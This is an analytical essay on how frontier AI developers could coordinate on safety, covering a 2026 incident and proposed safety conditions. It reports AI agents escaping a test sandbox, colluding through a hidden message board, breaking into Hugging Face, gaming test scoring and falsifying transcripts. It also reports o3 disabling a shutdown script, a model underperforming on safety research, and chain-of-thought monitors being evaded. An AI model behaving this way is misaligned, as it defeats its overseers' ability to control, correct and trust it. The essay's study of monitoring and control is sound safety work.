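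A company that designs both the training and the tests may overlook the same problem in both, and a rival is less likely to miss it. Anthropic's praise for o3 is also more convincing than OpenAI's own praise would have been. But each company chose its own tests, so the results can't be used to compare all the models directly. The exercise also covered only released models, whereas an unreleased research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident.

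OpenAI called the exercise a pilot. It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated it, but it has probably not become routine, since Jakub Pachocki was still asking developers to check each other's safety claims in November 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company wrote that the attack matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting", KQED reports, but did not say whose agent it was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day staff connected the activity to the breach. OpenAI told Hugging Face, and made its role public on 21 July.

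In that first account, OpenAI (2026) said that the cybersecurity test had run with reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have kept the models off the internet. The models had escaped through a flaw in a piece of software, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had used accounts on four other services during the attack, and that the more capable of the models was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

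OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the fullest account, starting two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents in shared software, although they were supposed to work separately. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. Staff rebuilt the software and resumed testing. Within days the agents had set up a new message board and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had not been running on these tests.

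OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had not mentioned in its July posts that agents were cooperating.

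OpenAI wrote in July that the models were after the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could make impossible tasks look solved. Agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined in anyway. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, though all the examples the investigators found were small trials. Other developers need to know this because they would search their records differently for one agent stealing answers than for hundreds of agents working together and tampering with the evidence.

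The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, which left out most of the agents' earlier activity in training and their later attack on OpenAI's own network. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its internal investigation. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators, who took no payment, could state whether they thought anything important was missing. They had six days on site and so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

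### What other developers found in their own records

Anthropic started searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company went through 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything. A mistake in setting up the tests had left the internet connection open, so Claude had not needed to break out of them.

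Irregular, the outside firm that ran those tests, also worked for OpenAI. It told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had reached the internet in the same way. On 3 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate problem in its own testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of the 19 events the institute identified involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another developer's. In one of those two, the OpenAI model used a login token that the other developer's agent had left exposed. Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

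The UK institute's own monitoring had caught its incident, so not all of this was due to OpenAI's announcement. But Anthropic's search shows how much one public report can achieve. Evaluators that work for several companies are also well placed to pass on warnings, because a mistake in one of their test environments can affect all their clients.

Anthropic's first report was incomplete and partly wrong. In August the company found the January incident, which its first search had missed, and it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as severe. It also withdrew its explanation that Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task.

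Dario Amodei concluded in September that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

### The cryptography disclosure

OpenAI made the July incident public within two days of its security alert. A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and told the public last.

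Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The public learned of it on 2 December, when US agencies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting encryption now in use. The National Security Agency called these "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but said in a joint statement with two other agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports. Anthropic had published unrelated research on newer encryption standards two days before the announcement. On 3 December the British agency confirmed that the discovery announced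 by the US agencies was valid and separate from Anthropic's research.

The companies finally issued a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026). They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. But they said that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and that both companies would move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

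Most organisations can protect themselves with that much information, because the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak. It was therefore reasonable to withhold the rest. It is easier to be open about a weakness that doesn't yet threaten anyone. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher, neither of which put working systems at risk.

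The staging in December was less successful. For three days the public knew that AI had found something serious but not who had found it or how worried to be. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Every capable research group also learned from the announcement that there was something to find. That was hard to avoid, since people won't replace their encryption without a reason, but one agreed statement on 2 December would have created the same hazard with less confusion.

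Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, but they did not say in the joint statement whether they had told Google, Meta or anyone else which algorithms are weak. A rival that doesn't know will find it harder to block the most dangerous requests, and might stumble on the same weaknesses and publish them.

### A minimal incident report

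OpenAI's disclosures in July and August were largely voluntary. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four categories apply only after actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth applies only if a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to Mission Local, a California official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

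Even when California's law applies, it requires little information. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the form has four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers have 15 days to file it. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to determine whether a model was deceptive before reporting the incident, which it often can't do until it has investigated. They suggest a brief notice first and a fuller account later.

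A minimal report that developers could agree on without waiting for new laws might look like this:

| Part | Minimum content |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | Staff confirm that a model got access its operators had not allowed, contacted other agents through a forbidden channel, or tampered with records. Training and internal tests count, and nobody has to show harm or intent. |
| First notice | Which barrier failed, when it failed and when staff noticed; the type of model; which safeguards were off; who outside is affected; whether the activity continues; what others should check |
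| Full report | Causes, earlier warning signs, repairs, remaining doubts, and corrections to the first notice |
| Deadlines | Affected outsiders immediately; first notice within 72 hours; full report within 30 days |
| Recipients | A trusted third party, which passes a version without attack details to other developers and governments; the public once the flaws are repaired |

The trigger requires staff to confirm what happened, because automatic alerts are far too common to use on their own. The first stage of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, but the full search found only the same four incidents. The third party could be the Forum or an independent body. The planned US–China hotline might carry the most urgent notices to Chinese developers.

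In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI team saw forbidden messages and internet access in late May, so the first notice would have been due around the start of June, nearly six weeks before the break-in. To complete it, someone would have had to find out whether the activity was continuing, and might have discovered the message board while checking. Other developers would have known to check whether their own sealed tests were really sealed. Once Anthropic looked, it found its first three incidents in only two days, and the earliest dated from April.

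If the team had missed that chance, the security incident that OpenAI opened on 5 July would have made a report due by 8 July, two days before the agents found the login details they used against Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, well after the attack. A report on the 19 July alert would have been due by 22 July, but OpenAI went public on 21 July without any such rule. Reporting would therefore have been most useful for the early signs, which are also the easiest to dismiss.

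Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an agent had attacked it, while OpenAI's agents were still working inside OpenAI's own network. The third party should therefore also accept reports from victims and ask every developer whether the agent could be theirs, which might have saved three days in this case.

A first notice written within 72 hours would probably have got the motive wrong, as OpenAI's public account did, so recipients would have to treat it as provisional. Developers also have a reason not to search thoroughly, because a company that does so and reports four incidents can seem more dangerous than one that never searched. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. Keeping ratings confidential, as INPO does for nuclear plants, serves a similar purpose. It would also help if each company reported how many transcripts it had searched and how, so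 that a low number of incidents would count in its favour only after a thorough search.

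## Setting the conditions a model must meet before it is made more capable

Developers would learn from prompt incident reports what has gone wrong with their existing models, but they would still need to decide what must be true of those models before anyone builds more capable ones. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that safe development depends on three abilities: building new levels of capability safely, tracking and forecasting the danger, and holding development back when safety requires it. Safe starting conditions connect these abilities by specifying which findings about danger should hold development back.

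Rivals can use a condition only if a model could fail it. They would have to fix the test and the failing result beforehand, and decide what happens when the result is unclear. They would also have to agree on when to test. Many safeguards apply at release, but a model that does AI research can shape its successor before the public sees either of them. A checklist that an outsider could judge might look like this:

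| Condition | What the developer must show | The model fails if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aims | It stays within what people have allowed, even when it thinks nobody is checking | It does worse than its predecessor on tests the developer has never seen, or nobody can tell whether it recognised them as tests |
| Monitorability | Monitors catch misbehaviour that testers have planted | They catch less than an agreed share, or clearly less than in the previous model |
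| Security of the weights | A hired team as skilled as a stated class of attacker cannot copy them | The team succeeds, or could have moved enough data out unnoticed |
| Human oversight of research | Named people can explain and undo what AI agents did | Reviewers miss too many planted errors, or nobody can explain a change that went into a new model |
| Ability to stop | Staff can halt every copy within a stated time | A drill overruns, a copy keeps running, or the model interferes |

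### The model's aims

Testers infer a model's aims from its behaviour because nobody can read them off its parameters. They put the model in situations where it could gain by lying or overstepping its instructions, and count how often it does so. If it behaves well in all of 3,000 trials, the true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, since the usual 95% upper bound after n clean trials is about 3/n. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day would misbehave a thousand times a day. The bound holds only if the trials resemble real work and the model doesn't act differently when it recognises a test.

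Models can act differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 to follow written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking a restriction, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made it less likely to act covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests.

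Tests of auditing methods give firmer evidence when researchers already know what is wrong with the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, failed. Auditors should therefore insist on that access, though an aim that researchers have planted may be easier to find than one that a more capable model is trying to conceal.

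A developer whose model fails a test can train it further and test it again. If the model then passes, the training may have removed the fault or may only have taught the model to pass. An outsider could tell which only by using tests that played no part in the training, so the checklist includes them. Without such tests, evidence about any model's aims remains weak.

### Monitorability

Researchers from several competing developers have already agreed on a technical claim about monitoring. In July 2025, about 40 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, non-profits, universities and the UK's AI Security Institute published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led the paper, and Mark Chen of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind were among those who co-wrote it.

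Their claim is based on how language models compute. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of consecutive steps before it has to write something down. If a model has 100 layers and each performs one step, a plan that needs 1,000 consecutive steps requires about ten rounds of writing and rereading, and a monitor can read what the model wrote. Korbak and colleagues argued that models have to write out their reasoning on hard enough tasks, and often do so on easier ones too. Complicated sabotage would probably be hard enough to require this, though Korbak and colleagues didn't expect monitors to catch everything.

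They called the opportunity fragile because ordinary engineering decisions could end it:

- reinforcement learning that rewards only results may let the reasoning drift away from readable language;
- training a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning may teach it to hide the rest;
- new designs may let a model pass its intermediate thoughts along as numbers, with no words to read.

They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

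Two experiments from earlier that year had shown that reading a model's reasoning helps to catch misbehaviour but can also miss it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught 95% of a model's systematic cheating on programming tasks when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. When they penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. At Anthropic, Chen, Benton and colleagues slipped hints into exam questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only about 25% of the cases where it used them. A model can use a hint without much reasoning, so this result doesn't contradict the claim about hard tasks. It does mean that on easy tasks, a transcript with no sign of misbehaviour is weak evidence that the model behaved well.

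Later findings were encouraging at first. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) reported that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not made them much harder to monitor. It also reported that a smaller model given longer to think could match a larger one while being easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computing power, so a developer that wants readable reasoning may have to spend more on computing.

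By September 2026 the outlook was worse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that reading the chain of thought was becoming less reliable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, called GPT-6 Astra's lack of monitorability alarming in a commentary on the essay. Leaked details of changes to the architecture had briefly made the situation look even worse than it was. Mowshowitz thought Pachocki had hurried to correct misunderstandings that might have started a race to the bottom on monitorability. Such a race would be easy to start, because a developer has a reason to give up readable reasoning if it believes a rival has done so to gain performance. A joint promise to keep reasoning readable would remove that reason if each company could check that the others were keeping the promise.

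Looking inside a model is another way to monitor it. Amodei thinks that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can see what it is actually doing. Tools for looking inside a model would matter most if its chain of thought stopped being informative.

Even with a good monitor, people have to sort many false alarms from the real cases. If a million transcripts include 100 real cases of misbehaviour, a monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts will raise 10,094 alerts, of which only 95 are genuine. The agreed test should therefore measure how much misbehaviour staff catch after reviewing the alerts.

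### Security of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and ignore any agreement its makers have signed. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND sorted defences into five levels by the attackers they should stop, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought that stopping the most capable attackers would take much more investment over the coming years. Developers could use these levels to specify which attackers their weights are secure against.

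Some defences, such as a limit on how fast data can leave a network, are easy to measure. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it out in less than six hours. At one megabyte a second, copying it would take 23 days, and staff would have a much better chance of noticing. An inspector can test the limit by trying to send out a harmless file of the same size.

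Anthropic reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic's own models did much of the searching, and that the company keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. This separation makes sense because an attacker may get into one part of a company without reaching the model weights. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October friendly hackers broke into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' software.

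It would be rash to assume that any frontier developer can stop a determined state from stealing its model weights. Anthropic is using part of its training delay to better protect the next model's weights, so it apparently wasn't satisfied with its existing security. Defenders must now also consider that a model might steal its own weights, since OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own network in July.

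### Human oversight of AI-run research

Parekh describes three stages of automation. In the first, people design and grade experiments with AI's help. In the second, AI does most of the work under human supervision. In the third, AI builds its successor without human involvement. He places the industry in the second stage, where the amount of supervision matters most.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. If every researcher spent two hours a day reviewing the agents' work, each hour of it would get less than five minutes of review. At thirty agent workdays per human workday, it would get half a minute. Reviewers could read only a sample, or have other models check what they don't read, but models with similar training may miss the same problems.

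The figures developers publish, such as how often a person stepped in, show that people are present but not how much they notice. An auditor could learn more by inserting 300 flawed or sabotaged changes into the normal flow of work and counting how many the reviewers miss. If the reviewers caught all 300, the true miss rate would probably be below 1%, by the same rule as before. The flaws would need to be subtle, because a capable model would not choose obvious ones.

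It is harder to notice when an AI does less than it could. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194*, a roundup of one week's news in November, that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A weak result may only mean that a task is difficult, so an overseer needs other evidence of what the model can do, such as its performance on similar tasks unrelated to safety. If a model did poorly on purpose, it would fail the condition on aims as well, and developers counting on AI to help solve alignment would have to reconsider their plans.

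### The ability to stop

Staff must be able to stop a model, and the company must be willing to let them. OpenAI has shown some willingness. In September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The technical ability is less certain. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Nobody was in danger, and the model may only have been trying to finish its task, but it had ignored a plain instruction. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents kept working inside the company's network for days after the breach at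 Hugging Face. Staff can't stop activity they haven't noticed, so a realistic drill should begin with an agent misbehaving somewhere without staff being told.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once someone else has downloaded it, so the model then fails this condition. An agreement would have to either bar the release of open weights above a certain capability or require stronger evidence on the other conditions before release. Meta and several Chinese developers would have more to lose from either rule than OpenAI or Anthropic.

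### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI endorsed the general idea of such conditions on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue that AI should give people more power, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit its capabilities. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and say that passing each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026).

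The first principle would apply even to a perfectly aligned model. Altman and Brockman's reason is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The limits could rise as people gain confidence in safety methods and become more capable themselves. The principle is stricter than the checklist above, which a trustworthy and closely watched superintelligence could in theory pass.

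As worded, the second principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible starting point, because the evidence on aims and oversight is much weaker without monitoring. It is also a bold choice for OpenAI, because its own main monitoring method has problems.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, but they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Downes's view that this amounts to saying there are no limits seems too harsh, since the post publicly commits OpenAI to a principle that others can quote back to it. But a developer could sign both principles without changing anything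 it does. To make the first threshold usable, OpenAI would have to publish a monitorability test and the score below which it would stop.

### The speed limit and the 14-day wait

On the same day, Dario Amodei proposed a numerical condition, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his description of it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", which recalls Fermi's reactor.

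Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work can go ahead. Amodei thinks even this wait is enough to prevent a new model from immediately improving its successor, and it gives people some time to study the model. He may lengthen the wait later. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) takes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals.

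A wait of w days costs a company much less than w days of progress, because its researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research r times as fast as the old one does, the company loses

w × (1 − 1/r)

days of work at the new speed. With r = 1.25, a 14-day wait costs 2.8 days and a 60-day wait costs 12. The limit matters more as the loop gets faster. A chain in which each model helps to build the next could have at most 26 links a year with a 14-day wait and 6 with a 60-day wait, even if training took no time at all.

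Gould and Bostock ran the proposals through the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI might improve itself. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might add a year or two. The exact delays depend on the model's assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that they are short because the best AI already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

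The wait depends on two loosely defined terms, so someone must decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. For instance, a better way to score training tasks can both remove a fault that teaches models to cheat and make the next model more capable.

A waiting period also doesn't require anyone to learn more about the model. On the fifteenth day, Anthropic may start using it whether or not its staff understand it. Amodei's outline for a law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government or licensed testers could block either step. Models that reached capability thresholds would be held back unless their safety and security had improved to match. Reece sees Amodei as more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how far it gets ahead of people.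 The proposals are compatible, since a 60-day wait would give testers time to go through a checklist like the one above, provided that a failed or unfinished check extended the wait.

### Could any conditions be enough?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) think nobody knows under what conditions building superintelligence would be safe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that developers grow their models through training without understanding the result, so they can't choose its aims with any precision. Developers can practise on systems too weak to resist them. But they can't test their safeguards against a system able to overpower people until one exists, and if the safeguards fail then, nobody gets a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this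 to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

In November 2025 MIRI researchers drafted a treaty that follows from this view, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI applications. Training the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about ninety times the cap. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk, so MIRI also accepts that there could be conditions for going ahead, though it doesn't believe anyone can write them yet.

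Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop rather than just slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the companies have no good plan for what happens after they succeed. As far as he can see, not building superintelligence is the only alternative to letting AIs take charge that isn't worse and wouldn't collapse. OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed people is one answer to this problem, but only if the limit holds.

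Amodei thinks the probability of an AI disaster is not fixed but depends on how carefully companies train, test and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make the danger very small. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the rest of his position without arguing for it.

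Part of the disagreement is about whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose tests, monitors and human reviewers each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss one dangerous model in a thousand. But if one dangerous model in twenty is able and willing to deceive all three, at least 5% get through, fifty times as many. Developers who rely on layers of protection are assuming something close to independence, while MIRI expects a superintelligence to be able and willing to deceive every layer.

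Häggström's analogy of driving in fog suggests a way to test the two positions. Slowing down is enough if the driver can then stop within the distance he can see. For AI, that means finding out whether warnings come early enough and whether developers can act on them in time.

| Question | Evidence for going step by step | Evidence for a halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do lessons carry over to stronger models? | Developers predict a new model's faults correctly, several generations running | New models misbehave in ways that earlier ones gave no hint of |
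| Can people find hidden aims? | Independent teams find planted aims in the most capable models | They fail, or succeed only when they know what to look for |
| Does monitoring keep up? | Monitors catch as much or more as capability grows | They catch less, or developers learn of failures only from the damage |
| Do repairs last? | A corrected fault stays away in unfamiliar situations | It comes back in a form that passes the old tests |

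The evidence so far is mixed. Monitoring has been getting weaker, which supports a halt, but the success of Anthropic's audit teams supports the developers' position. OpenAI's pause in September showed that a developer can act on a warning, but by then the agent had already escaped. In the Hugging Face case, a team saw warning signs more than six weeks before the attack, and the company still failed to prevent it. Someone from MIRI could argue that the next system will give less warning, and a developer could argue that better reporting is the remedy. It would help if both sides wrote down their predictions before the next generation of models, since either can explain almost any single incident afterwards in a way that fits its view.

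AI developers and MIRI are closer on the present state of the science than they seem. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of alignment science both concede that the alignment problem is unsolved. If developers agreed to stop whenever a condition is unmet, and to count unclear evidence as unmet, they would halt for as long as MIRI is right and could continue once they could prove it wrong. MIRI's researchers would still have a reason to refuse, because a checklist can miss a dangerous model, and they argue that one such mistake with a superintelligence would be catastrophic.

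## Keeping the agreement lawful, checked and honoured

American developers might break the law by agreeing to stop whenever a safety condition is unmet. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and a promise between competitors to hold back their products is a standard example. Even if the promise were lawful, someone would need to check that the companies kept it, and the companies would need reasons to keep it after it became expensive.

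### Testing together and slowing down together

American courts condemn some agreements between competitors "per se", without asking whether they had a good purpose or did any harm. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead, whose November 2025 paper is about cooperation between frontier developers, thinks that joint safety tests and incident reports would probably survive the rule of reason. An agreed pause is much riskier, because the companies would be agreeing to curtail research and supply. He goes through four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities:

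| Version | What the developers do | Legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | Considerable; a court might apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Similar, with a better case for the rule of reason |
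| Legal requirement | They pause because the law says so | None |

A voluntary pause is both legally safe and weak in practice because no developer has promised anything to anyone. OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays in 2026 were voluntary in this sense.

Preventing a catastrophe wouldn't be a good enough defence, because the rule of reason is about competition and courts don't use it to weigh the public interest in general. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous, cheaply designed structures. The Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers defending a pause would do better to compare themselves to a sports league, whose teams have to agree on some restrictions to have any games to sell. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor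 and objective tests would strengthen that comparison, but it is still strained.

Joint testing carries its own legal risk. A company that examines a rival's unreleased model may learn the rival's release dates or product plans, and competitors can use such knowledge to collude. Using an outside tester that reports only whether the model crossed a threshold avoids most of this risk.

Official guidance doesn't help much. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They described "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to do harm, such as those between companies with no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them when Felstead wrote. He doubts that the old zones would have helped companies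 as large as the frontier developers much. Amodei still described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" in September 2026.

Felstead admits that good-faith work on safety may not break any existing law, and that the agencies have limited resources for bringing cases. He worries more that uncertainty will put companies off, especially since states and private plaintiffs can sue too, and a private plaintiff who wins can usually collect three times the damage. But OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any special exemption, so legal doubt is a poor excuse for not doing it again, though it is a better excuse for not signing a joint slowdown.

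### Ways to make a slowdown legal

The government could bring the companies together itself. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president consult industry about voluntary agreements that help national defence, and companies that carry out such an agreement get a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions this only as a subject for further work, but it looks like one of the more promising routes because the law already exists and the government already has a convenor. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would lead the new body. The FTC chairman's presence at a meeting wouldn't stop the Justice Department, a state or a private plaintiff from suing, so the companies would still need a formal agreement under the Act.

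Developers could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue over their agreement. In a business review, the department tells companies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will, or that it declines to say. None of these answers binds it later. Felstead suggests that developers hadn't asked because they feared the third answer, which would leave them worse off than not asking.

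A standards body could take on the common tests. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, with later amendments, guarantees the rule of reason for joint research ventures and for organisations that develop technical standards. Those that notify the government can also limit any damages to actual loss. The Act covers much of what developers would need to write a shared capability test, but not agreements on whether to supply a product, so a pause would need an amendment. Felstead proposes a narrow amendment for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time, and result from a process that others can review.

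A separate exemption could protect developers that share information about hazards. Congress passed one for cybersecurity threats in 2015, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for "frontier model risks". The bill would let developers exchange information and help each other prevent harm, while the agencies could still go to court to stop anticompetitive conduct. It would cover the incident reports described earlier but probably not a joint pause.

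The cleanest solution is a law that requires the slowdown, because companies that obey it aren't making an agreement. Amodei's proposed speed limit would work this way. But Congress would have to pass it, and Felstead offers his other routes partly because he expects gridlock. Developers can agree on tests without waiting for Congress, and a standards body could start on those at once. Any exemption beyond testing should be narrow, because the leading companies could otherwise call a capability dangerous mainly to keep cheaper rivals from selling it.

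### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have let outsiders test finished models for years, usually shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can also do damage inside the company long before customers use it, for instance by corrupting its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model, and a tester who sees only the model can't check these.

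An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Amodei gives evaluators three duties: to check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess both the models and how they are trained. He calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

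Anthropic started quickly. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of frontier models can go wrong and who own no shares in the company they evaluate.

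In METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published three weeks later, "no veto" meant that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, even though Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for them. METR also had the right to say whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That might be enough for a rival that only wants to know whether Anthropic has kept a promise.

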